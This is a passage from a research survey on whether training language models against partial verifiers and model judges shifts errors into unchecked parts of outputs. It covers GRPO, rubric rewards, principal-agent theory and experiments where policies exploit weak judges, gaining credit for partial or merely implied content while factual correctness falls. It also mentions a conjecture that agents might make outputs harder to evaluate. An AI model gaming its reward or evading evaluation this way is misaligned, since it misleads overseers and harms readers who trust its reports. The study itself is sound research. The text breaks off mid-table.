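# Whether errors move to the unchecked parts of partly verified AI outputs

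## Checked, judged and unscored parts of an output, and what it means for errors to move

When a language model writes a data report, a program can recompute the figures, but no program can fully check the prose about them. Developers train models against such automatic checks, and some of the concern is that this training may reduce the number of wrong figures while increasing the number of misinterpretations in the unchecked prose. People who say that errors "move" in this way can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

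### Rewards, checks and judges

In reinforcement learning, a model (the *policy*) produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the *reward*), and the training algorithm changes the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. In one widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt, for example eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the scorer accepts, including wrong answers.

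A *programmatic check* is a pass-or-fail test run by code. It may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program on sample inputs (a unit test), or recompute a percentage from the raw data. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes such checks as fast, cheap, objective and reproducible. It lists their main weaknesses as brittleness towards valid answers in an unexpected form and a lack of nuance. Most long outputs have only a *partial verifier*, a set of checks that covers only some of what makes the output good. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with such a verifier, a failed check is strong evidence of an error, but a pass means only that the checks found no violation.

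Developers use a *model judge*, a language model that reads an output and scores it, for qualities that code cannot test. A judge can handle free prose, but it may score the same output differently on two runs. Anthropic's guide advises calibrating it against human graders. OpenAI's *Graders*, the manual for a scoring tool that the company is now retiring, warns that the model being trained sometimes learns to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Its outputs then get high scores from the judge and low scores from human experts.

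Judges often work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for one task, each marked as met or not met. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each criterion a weight and calculates the reward from the marks. It adds up the weights of the good properties that the output has and the bad ones that it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights, which gives a reward between 0 and 1. An output with a serious fault can therefore still receive most of the reward. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a trade-off in which averaging many small judgments makes the reward less noisy, but partial credit rewards incomplete answers.

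A *hybrid reward* combines programmatic checks with a judge's score. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) built a simple one for instruction following. Code tests length, format and keywords, a judge decides whether the response meets every other constraint, and the reward is the average of the two 0-or-1 scores. Before training, they tested the scorers on pairs of responses, one of which followed the instruction better. When the worse response broke only constraints that code can test, code alone picked the right response 60.6% of the time and the judge alone 31.5%. When it broke only constraints of style or content, code was right 13.2% of the time and the judge 48.1%. Some of these scores are below the 50% expected from guessing, and ties may have counted as misses. The combination scored 58.1% overall, better than either alone, but it was still weaker on the constraints left to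 the judge.

The reward also depends on how the developer combines the scores. An output that passes the code check but fails the judge gets 0.5 if the scores are averaged and 0 if they are multiplied. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead score answers that fail the check in a band around 0 and answers that pass in a band around 1. A reward model (a model trained on preferences between pairs of answers) only ranks the answers within each band. The researchers chose this method because the two scorers err in opposite directions. On 750 answers to mathematics problems that are hard to verify, one rule-based checker accepted none of the wrong answers but only 68% of the right ones. The reward model, at its loosest threshold, accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

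Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepAnalyze*, have already used hybrid rewards to train a model to analyze data and write reports on it. Code first checks the format and gives a malformed output a reward of −1. If the format is valid and the task has a reference answer, the reward is the average of the answer's accuracy and a score for the quality of the steps that led to it.

### The checkout-page report

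Suppose an online shop tests a new checkout page and a model writes the report. The headline is "New checkout will lift revenue", and the finding below it is that the page raised purchases by 4.2% (p = 0.03). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the page had no effect, and analysts conventionally treat values below 0.05 as significant. A program reruns the calculation on the shop's data and confirms both numbers. The report still has three faults.

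Nobody assigned visitors to the old and new pages at random. Perhaps the new page went mostly to returning customers, who buy more anyway. In that case, the 4.2% difference is real but the word "raised" is unsupported, which is a fault of *interpretation*.

The analysis also tested twelve metrics, but the report mentions only one. If the page changed nothing, twelve independent tests at the 0.05 level would have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95^12) of producing at least one false positive. Metrics from one website usually rise and fall together, so the true figure is probably lower. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004, and the p-value of 0.03 is well above that. Leaving this out of the report is a fault of *caveats*.

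The headline also has a fault of *framing*, because it describes the result in terms of revenue when the shop measured purchases. Customers may buy more often but spend less each time.

All three have counterparts in the taxonomy in *How Data Narratives Go Wrong* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which is based on earlier literature and 700 real data narratives. The causal claim is an example of spurious causal inference. The selection among twelve metrics resembles post-hoc tuning, which includes p-hacking, and the headline combines title slant with a misused metric. Another category, evidence distortion, covers claims that use real statistics to support a stronger conclusion than the statistics warrant. Causal errors were the most common in the collection, but it came largely from controversial websites and claims that fact-checkers had rated false or partly true, so their frequency there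 is weak evidence of how common they are in reports written by models.

The two numbers are the *checked part* of the checkout report. The reward determines which part each of the three faults falls in. If a rubric has a criterion for whether the report justifies its causal claim, the interpretation is in the *judged part*, which only a model judge scores. If no criterion covers the number of metrics, the missing caveat is in the *unscored part*, which affects the report's quality but isn't scored by any check or judge. The judged and unscored parts together are the *unchecked parts*. A developer can change what falls in each part. For example, code could compare a log of every metric the analysis tested with the number the report discloses, and the caveat would then be checked.

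In existing benchmarks, part of an output can go unscored even though nobody decided that it was unimportant. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert reports, checks only the claims that it classes as verifiable against the report's cited sources, and a judge scores five further dimensions, including analytical soundness. That judge would at least assess the checkout report's interpretation. In *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a benchmark for time-series analysis, the factual check excludes headers, hedges and rhetorical sentences, and a separate quality judge scores only genre, structure and readability. The headline and the missing caveat could both go unscored unless the benchmark's list of required key points covered them. Both benchmarks grade finished reports and are not training rewards, though a developer could easily turn either into one.

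### Four claims about where errors go

The following numbers are invented. A model writes 1,000 reports like the one on the checkout page. A developer trains it using a program that checks the calculations, and the trained model writes another 1,000 reports on the same data. Calculation errors fall from 200 to 40, and interpretation errors rise from 150 to 240. Readers catch 60% of the calculation errors and 20% of the interpretation errors, both before and after training.

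| Invented example, 1,000 reports | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation errors | 200 | 40 | −160 |
| Interpretation errors | 150 | 240 | +90 |
| **All errors** | **350** | **280** | **−70** |
| Calculation errors that readers miss (40%) | 80 | 16 | −64 |
| Interpretation errors that readers miss (80%) | 120 | 192 | +72 |
| **All errors that readers miss** | **200** | **208** | **+8** |

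Interpretation errors made up 43% of all errors before training and 86% after it. Much of this rise would have occurred even if no errors had moved. If interpretation errors had stayed at 150, their share would still have risen to 79%, because training removed most of the calculation errors. This is the *composition effect*, in which unchecked errors become a larger share of all errors only because training removed checked ones. The effect is extreme in reviews that look only at outputs that passed a reliable check, because nearly all the remaining errors are unchecked ones.

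*Relocation* means that training against the checks caused the policy to commit more unchecked errors than it otherwise would have, in this case 90 more. The new misreadings need not be in the same reports as the repaired calculations. Economic models of effort split between rewarded and unrewarded work give a reason to expect relocation, but showing it requires a comparison. The untrained model is one possible baseline. A copy trained for equally long on a different reward is a better one, because any training might produce longer reports, which would leave more room for misreadings. The *relocation rate* is the number of additional unchecked errors per checked error removed, here 90/160, or 0.56.

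We can't tell from either claim whether the reports got better. *Total error* fell from 350 to 280, even with substantial relocation. *Undetected error*, the number of mistakes that readers fail to notice, rose from 200 to 208. A developer who audits every report in full would call the training a success, but a shop manager who acts on whatever looks right would be slightly worse off.

### The break-even rule

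Whether the totals rise or fall depends on the relocation rate and on how well readers catch each type of error. If training removes *R* checked errors and the relocation rate is *r*, training adds *rR* unchecked errors. The total number of errors changes by *rR* − *R*, so it falls whenever *r* is below 1.

For undetected error, let readers detect a share *c* of checked errors and a share *u* of unchecked ones. Training removes *R*(1 − *c*) errors that readers would have missed and adds *rR*(1 − *u*) that they will miss. Undetected error therefore falls only if

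*r* < (1 − *c*) / (1 − *u*).

In the example this threshold is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and the rate of 0.56 is just above it. At any rate between 0.5 and 1, there are fewer errors in total but more unnoticed ones. If readers caught both types equally well, the threshold would be 1, and unnoticed errors could not rise while total errors fell.

The threshold drops quickly as checked errors become easier to catch. A shop that has code to recompute the figures during training can also run it on every finished report. If this raises *c* from 60% to 95%, the threshold falls to 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06, so six or seven new misreadings per hundred repaired calculations are enough to cancel the reduction in undetected errors. Training against the check still reduces the work of correcting figures, but it does much less to protect the reader, because the check would have caught most of those mistakes anyway.

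The rule treats the detection rates as fixed, but training might change them. If the trained model wrote more persuasively and readers caught only 10% of its interpretation errors, they would miss 216 of the 240, and undetected error would reach 232.

It also treats every error as equally bad. Reporting 4.2% instead of 4.1% does the shop no harm, while a false causal claim may lead it to rebuild its checkout. A misplaced decimal point can also do more damage than a clumsy headline. We can account for these differences by weighting errors by harm. If an unchecked error does *k* times the harm of a checked one on average, we divide both thresholds by *k*. With *k* = 2, total harm falls only at relocation rates below 0.5 and undetected harm only below 0.25, so the invented training run, at 0.56, would increase both.

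### Errors that the check wrongly passes

Some errors stay in the checked part and survive training because the check tests the right thing but gives the wrong verdict. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) models a simple version of this with a numerical check that accepts any answer within a set relative error of the truth. At a tolerance of 0.1, a checkout report claiming 4.6% instead of 4.2% would pass. At the paper's other setting, a tolerance of 1, 8% would pass too.

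Gupta and Joshi's survey finds that whether a checker tends to reject right outputs or accept wrong ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Answer checkers in mathematics err mostly by rejecting right answers, whereas unit tests tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Xu and colleagues looked at programs from two small models that had passed the public tests of three coding benchmarks, and found that between 20% and 67% of them were wrong. On logic puzzles, 73% to 78% of the passing answers were wrong, but there the checking code tested only the format and the permitted values, so most of those errors are better described as outside what the check covered.

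Wrong answers can keep passing a check during training without becoming more common. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, rewarded a small model for passing a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and then checked its answers against a larger set of about a hundred per task. Close to half of the rewarded answers that failed the larger set were wrong programs, and the rest reflected quirks of the tests. The untrained model had already been writing the same wrong programs, and their share did not grow over 400 training steps, so the errors had not moved and the original tests had kept rewarding them.

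Wrong passes call for a stricter check, whereas a fault in an unchecked part calls for a new criterion or a human reader. Wrong passes also distort measurement. Suppose a hand count found the 200 calculation errors before training, but the 40 afterwards were counted by the check, which had wrongly passed another 30. Training then removed 130 calculation errors, not 160. The true relocation rate is 90/130, or 0.69, but a reviewer who trusted the check would have reported 90/160, or 0.56.

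## Economic and mathematical models of rewarding only part of quality

A *principal–agent problem* arises when one party (the principal) wants work done, another (the agent) does it, and the principal can tie pay to only some of what matters. In 1991, economists showed when such pay draws effort away from the unmeasured part of a job, and AI researchers have since applied the reasoning to reward functions. Their models include a mechanism by which training against a partial verifier could move errors into the unchecked parts of an output. Under some conditions in the same models, the errors would not move, or the unchecked parts would improve.

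### Paying for one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the tested basics and neglect creative thinking.

In the simplest version of the model, a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills (*t*₁) and higher-order thinking (*t*₂). Tests measure *t*₁ with random error, and nothing measures *t*₂. The school pays a fixed salary plus a bonus of α per unit of measured performance. Effort has a personal cost *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) to the teacher, who adds basic-skills teaching until the next unit costs as much as the bonus pays. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers also do some higher-order teaching for no bonus, until more would become a burden.

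Suppose a higher bonus leads the teacher to do one more unit of basic-skills teaching. Effort on higher-order thinking then changes by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, where *C*₁₂ is how much that extra unit adds to the marginal cost of higher-order teaching (the cost of the next unit), and *C*₂₂ is how much an extra unit of higher-order teaching adds to the same marginal cost. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are *substitutes*, and the unmeasured teaching shrinks because drilling leaves the teacher more tired for everything else. If *C*₁₂ is negative, they are *complements*, and the unmeasured teaching grows, perhaps because students who read well are easier to teach anything else.

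As long as the teacher does some of both, the bonus that maximizes the joint gain of school and teacher is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each kind of teaching, and *C*₁₁ is the counterpart of *C*₂₂ for basic skills. The denominator lowers the bonus when the teacher dislikes risk (*r*) and the tests are noisy (σ²), an effect with no obvious equivalent in training a language model. The numerator, which does carry over, is the value of an extra unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces.

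The best bonus depends heavily on the sign of *C*₁₂, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ignore risk, so that the denominator is 1, and let both kinds of teaching be worth 1 per unit. If each extra unit of drilling displaces half a unit of higher-order teaching, the best bonus is 0.5, half of what the measured teaching is worth. If the displacement is the same but higher-order teaching is worth 3 per unit, the best bonus is −0.5, and the school would do better to penalize high test scores. If the tasks are complements, so that each extra unit of drilling adds half a unit of higher-order teaching, and both are again worth 1, the best bonus is 1.5. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ corresponds to the relocation rate in the break-even rule, and *B*₂/*B*₁ corresponds to the harm weight.

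Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyze an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail, and the contractor finds an hour spent on either equally burdensome. Any bonus for speed then leads the contractor to put all their effort into speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This result assumes the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus and to divide it as the homeowner asks.

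Their paper's other remedy is to split the job. They show that when two identical workers share many tasks and one is to work more than the other, the one who works more should get the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other should get the hard-to-measure tasks. For the checkout report, a developer could train one model against the recalculation check to produce the figures and have a separate model, never trained against that check, write the interpretation. Training on the figures could then no longer make the interpretation worse, though splitting the job would not in itself make the interpretation good.

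### From contracts to reward functions

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract that leaves things out. Designers may not think of every circumstance, may find a fuller specification too expensive to build, or may want something that no known technique can turn into a trainable reward. The paper therefore treats incomplete rewards as routine and examines how to design well around the gaps.

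Their example is a self-driving car. A designer can reward it for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but it's difficult to reward it for accommodating other drivers. As with the teacher's bonus, they conclude that the designer may have to reward quick arrival less than is technically possible, and should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward altogether. For the checkout report, this would mean giving less weight to the recalculation check, even though it is the most reliable part of the reward.

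The analogy is imperfect because a human worker arrives with preferences and the contract has to make the work worthwhile, whereas training changes the policy itself and the designer chooses the goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest still arises whenever the reward as written differs from what the designer wants. They also point out that human contracts work partly because people fill the gaps. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract never mentions, because breaking it could bring a bill, criticism or guilt. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid the vase. Language models learn from human writing and may have absorbed some of these unwritten terms, which would be their closest equivalent to the teacher's unpaid effort.

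It's also less clear what counts as effort for a language model. It could be the words in a report of limited length, the computation used to reason before answering, or the capacity of the network. Calculation and interpretation could be substitutes in one of these and complements in another. A policy that fills a 500-word report with recalculated figures has fewer words left for caveats, but one that learns to go through the shop's data carefully may be more likely to notice that the analysis tested twelve metrics. A developer can't learn from economic theory which effect is larger.

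### Optimizing an incomplete proxy to the end

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the principal accounts for the side effects of pay when setting it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a principal who picks an incomplete objective and leaves the agent to optimize it indefinitely.

In their model, the state of the world is a list of *L* attributes, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), and the human's utility *U*(*s*) rises with each attribute. The constraint *F*(*s*) ≤ 0 (they write *C* for *F*) represents limited resources. *F* also rises with each attribute, so at the limit, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute *i* has a lowest possible value *b*_i. The agent maximizes a *proxy*, a stand-in objective that depends on only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*.

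By Theorem 1, if the process settles at some state *s**, then every attribute *k* that the proxy omits is at its minimum, *s**_k = *b*_k. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources on a rewarded attribute, which would increase the proxy, so the process would not yet have settled.

The minimum might be tolerable, but Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it can be arbitrarily bad. The set of states with *F*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is compact for every *u* if and only if, for every utility level *u*, every continuous increasing proxy on fewer than *L* attributes and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a threshold *B* such that complete optimization leaves the human with utility of at most *u* whenever *b*_k < *B*. Compactness here means, roughly, that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either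 impossible or bad. So if every trade-off eventually stops being worthwhile and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy can make the human's utility as low as you like.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy contains only revenue and engagement. Utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting value. In their calculations, this happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

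In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, so utility is 16, and no attribute can fall below zero. As the agent shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 each and the other two at zero. But if diversity and well-being start at 5, the system has slack and initial utility is only 12, so ending at 14.1 is an improvement. Theorem 2 rules out an improvement only when an omitted attribute can fall low enough. A clumsy headline on the checkout report probably can't do enough damage to meet that condition, but a false causal claim might.

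The designer can do better by updating the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. If the proxy contains the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. The designer must revise the proxy before conditions change too much, so the agent must act slowly relative to the revisions. In the example that starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, revenue and engagement begin with a sensitivity of 0.5 and the others with 0.07. The designer should stop when every attribute reaches 5, because all four sensitivities are then equal.

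This guarantee requires that the agent lower an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one. If the agent might destroy value for almost no gain, the best guaranteed policy is to switch it off at once. The human must also see the whole state at each revision, including the attributes the proxy omits, and a developer doesn't have this view of the unscored part of a report. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a related limit for training against an automatic check. If the check is the only source of information about correctness, the complete training record looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong, so more logging doesn't help, but having humans audit some of the responses does.

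### Effective weights and the distortion index

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI training. They draw the strongest conclusion from it, claiming that any optimized AI agent will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover.

Their agent divides a fixed effort budget *B* among *N* dimensions of quality. Effort *e*_i produces quality *g*_i(*e*_i), with diminishing returns, and each dimension has a true value *w*_i above zero. The evaluation covers only *K* of the dimensions and gives each of those a reward weight *r*_i. The agent behaves as if it maximized total quality using these *effective weights*:

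- λ*r*_i + (1 − λ)*w*_i for a dimension that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)*w*_i for one that it does not

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives behavior, as opposed to the principal's true objective. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing how the agent behaves with and without evaluation. Effort on unrewarded quality comes only from the term (1 − λ)*w*_i, just as it came only from the teacher's willingness to work unpaid in the older model.

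The *distortion index* *D*_i is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true value. It equals 1 − λ for every unrewarded dimension and is higher for every rewarded one. By Proposition 1, the agent divides its effort differently from an ideal agent that has the same budget but uses the true values, and the total value of its output is lower. It also puts no more effort into any unrewarded dimension than the ideal agent does, and strictly less if both put some effort into every dimension.

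The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent gave an unrewarded dimension more effort than the ideal agent would. Every other dimension has an equal or higher distortion index, so with diminishing returns the agent would do this only if it also exceeded the ideal effort in all of them. Its total effort would then exceed the budget, which is impossible. The loss of value follows because only the ideal division of effort achieves the maximum.

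Wang and Huang want developers to calculate the index before deployment and use it to find vulnerable dimensions. When the reward comes from a neural network, developers can obtain *r*_i by measuring how the score responds to small changes in each quality, and ask experts for *w*_i. Wang and Huang leave empirical tests to future work. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes an index of the same name but calculates it from how well a set of test probes covers each dimension. The experiments listed as validating the library don't include this index.

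### A worked example with a check and a judge

This example applies these formulas to the checkout report with invented numbers. Quality in each dimension is the square root of effort, and the effort budget is 1. Calculation and interpretation each have a true value of 1, and λ is 0.8. Effort in each dimension is therefore proportional to the square of its effective weight.

If the reward covers only calculation, with weight 1, the effective weights are 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1 for calculation and 0.2 for interpretation. Their squares are 1 and 0.04, so calculation gets 1/1.04 of the effort, or 96%. A hybrid reward adds a judge with weight 0.5. An accurate judge rewards good interpretation, which raises the effective weight of interpretation to 0.6. A misled judge rewards appearance, such as confident prose and tidy formatting, giving it an effective weight of 0.4 even though it has no value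 to the reader. This last case goes slightly beyond Wang and Huang's model, in which every dimension has some true value.

| Invented example | Effort on calculation | Effort on interpretation | Effort on appearance | Total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 1.41 |
| Check only | 0.96 | 0.04 | – | 1.18 |
| Check and accurate judge | 0.74 | 0.26 | – | 1.37 |
| Check and misled judge | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.10 |

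The accurate judge recovers most of the loss, even when its score has half the weight of the check. The misled judge gives worse results than no judge, because the policy shifts effort from useful work to appearance. Most of that effort comes from calculation, which had more to begin with.

Real judges are probably somewhere in between. If a judge splits its weight of 0.5 between interpretation and appearance, total quality matches the check-only result when about a fifth of that weight goes to interpretation, and exceeds it when the share is larger. The threshold is low because interpretation gets so little effort to begin with that a small increase improves it a lot. This favors hybrid rewards only on total quality, because the calculation leaves out whether readers notice the remaining errors.

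The example also shows that Wang and Huang misinterpret their index. They state that, when returns are the same in every dimension, a rewarded dimension gets too much effort if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. With the check alone, the index for calculation is 1, yet effort on calculation rises from 0.50 to 0.96. The correct threshold, 0.72 here, is the value of a little more budget to the agent divided by its value to the ideal agent. The ranking still identifies interpretation as the most neglected dimension, and Proposition 1 doesn't depend on the mistake.

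Wang and Huang give another reason for pessimism about judges. They argue that an agent with more tools has many more dimensions of quality, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, ten tools create at least 55 dimensions and twenty create at least 210, so coverage shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs. They also argue that having one judge assess the whole output would not solve this, because a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however complex the judge.

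That answer conflicts with their own model, in which the agent maximizes a single number, a weighted sum of qualities. If every reward weight equalled the true value, maximizing that sum would produce the ideal division of effort. A single score can therefore cover many dimensions, and its effect depends on which qualities it responds to and how strongly. They also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that a sufficiently capable agent would start spending effort on making its outputs harder to evaluate. If so, a judge that was accurate at the start of training might not stay accurate.

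### What "inevitable" does and does not mean

Wang and Huang call Proposition 1 the "Inevitability of Distortion". Under their assumptions, an agent under incomplete evaluation does inevitably neglect the unrewarded dimensions compared with an ideal agent. The proposition doesn't establish how large the neglect is, and the distortion can be too small to matter. In the check-only example, the loss of total quality is 17% at λ = 0.8, 5% at λ = 0.5 and about 0.1% at λ = 0.1.

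The theorem also doesn't cover everything called reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, separates under-investment in unmeasured qualities from exploiting visible tests or manipulating the environment they run in, and advises against combining them into one rate. Under-investment requires only a limited budget and a reward that omits some qualities, not malice or deception.

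The comparison with an ideal agent matters even more for relocation. The ideal agent corresponds to a policy with the same budget whose reward covers every dimension at its true value, not to the policy before training. Proposition 1 could therefore hold even if the policy's interpretation improved throughout training, as long as a complete reward would have improved it more. An untrained language model also doesn't start with the ideal division of its budget. If it neglects calculation, a reward for calculation can move it towards that division and then past it, just as the recommender's utility rose before it fell.

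The model holds the budget fixed, but training can also raise it. Suppose the untrained policy divides its effort evenly, and training against the check alone shifts the division to 96:4 while making the policy more capable in every dimension, which amounts to a larger budget. Total quality improves if the budget grows by a factor of more than 1.44, but interpretation improves only if the factor is more than 13. Between those figures, the reports get better overall while their interpretation gets worse. With the accurate judge, interpretation improves once the budget grows by a factor of 1.9.

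Moya and colleagues compare a policy with its own earlier state, without using an ideal agent. Let *p* be the share of responses that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted responses that are wrong. Correct responses then make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total. If training raises *p* from 50% to 80% and *q* from 20% to 30% (invented figures), correct responses rise from 40% to 56% and accepted errors from 10% to 24%. Both grow because the policy produces fewer rejected responses. The share of correct responses falls only while the loss from a rising *q* outweighs the gain from a rising *p*. They also find that *q* can fall during training, when learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones moves the policy away from accepted errors more strongly than the reward for those errors moves it toward them. This resembles the case of complementary tasks in Holmstrom and Milgrom's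 model.

Wang and Huang leave such complementarity out of their main result, which assumes that effort on one dimension affects only that dimension. They acknowledge that effort on a rewarded quality may also improve an unrewarded one, but claim that under-investment persists as long as the connection is imperfect. A small change to the worked example contradicts this. If each unit of effort on calculation also counts as 0.2 units of effort on interpretation, because careful work with the data reveals its limits, the loss from rewarding calculation alone drops from 17% to under 4%. If the spillover is 0.4 or more, the loss disappears, because even the ideal agent would put all its effort into calculation. The connection is still imperfect in that case, since direct effort on interpretation would also improve interpretation.

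These economic models all describe effort or quality, whereas relocation is about the number of errors. A policy that puts less effort into interpretation might make more false causal claims, or it might just write less interpretation. A checkout report that gave only the two numbers would be poor, but it would contain no misreadings. An experiment on whether errors have moved therefore has to count them and record how much interpretation the policy wrote.

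## Training experiments with incomplete rubrics

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers trained policies against incomplete rubrics and then measured qualities that the rubrics left out. A model judge scored every criterion, so these experiments test whether faults move from the judged part of an output to the unscored part. Their results apply to programmatic checks only by inference. The inference is reasonable when the faults come from what the reward omits, because a policy trained only to get its calculations right also gets no reward for adding a missing caveat. It is weaker when the faults come from the judge, which may accept a vague mention of a result as the result itself, a mistake that a program recalculating a percentage won't make.

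### A weak judge, a strong judge and a reference panel

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues ran the most detailed of these experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train four copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on about 12,500 medical prompts and two on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one copy trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the other against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. The paper calls these judges "verifiers", although both are language models. The strong judge costs much more to run, which is partly why developers still often use weak ones.

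A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect the reward. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

With this design, Mahmoud and colleagues could separate two faults. In a *judge error*, the training judge credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In a *rubric gap*, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

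### How wrong credit grew

Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria that the training judge had just started to accept were rejected by all three panel members. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end the panel rejected most of the policy's apparent new gains. Under the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, showed the same rise of about 25 percentage points, so the small size of the main policy doesn't explain it.

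These percentages cover only newly credited criteria. On the full rubrics, the policy still scored higher at the end of training than at the start. In the weak-judge medical run, the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36. The policy's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The weak judge's reward kept rising, so a developer watching only that reward would have had no reason to stop training.

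Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a requirement. In 35%, it credited something the response had only implied or had left without the required support, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. For example, the rubric for the checkout report might require it to say that visitors were not assigned at random and to explain how that could distort the result. A judge making the first type of mistake would give full credit to a report that left out the explanation.

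These proportions barely changed during training and were nearly the same under both judges, even though the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. The policy therefore seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more often rather than moving on to new ones.

The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives passes and fails equal weight. Human graders agree with each other about as well on similar tasks. The strong training judge scored 80 on the same test, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-judge runs may be the panel's errors rather than the training judge's. The contrast with the weak judge is more reliable, because that judge scored only 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

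Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so the paper also proposes a cheaper warning signal. The policy writes some answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what the rubric describes. In the weak-judge runs, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's reward peaked, and across all four runs its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. A developer can use the signal to decide when to stop training, but because it depends on the rubric, it can't detect a quality that the rubric omits.

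### The reversal under the strong judge

To look for rubric gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final policy from the strong-judge medical run, using 500 prompts and the same three panel models. The panel preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when not given it. Both comparisons produced a clear majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel chose the trained policy when given the rubric and the untrained model when not.

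The judges without the rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The changes below come from unrounded averages.

| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
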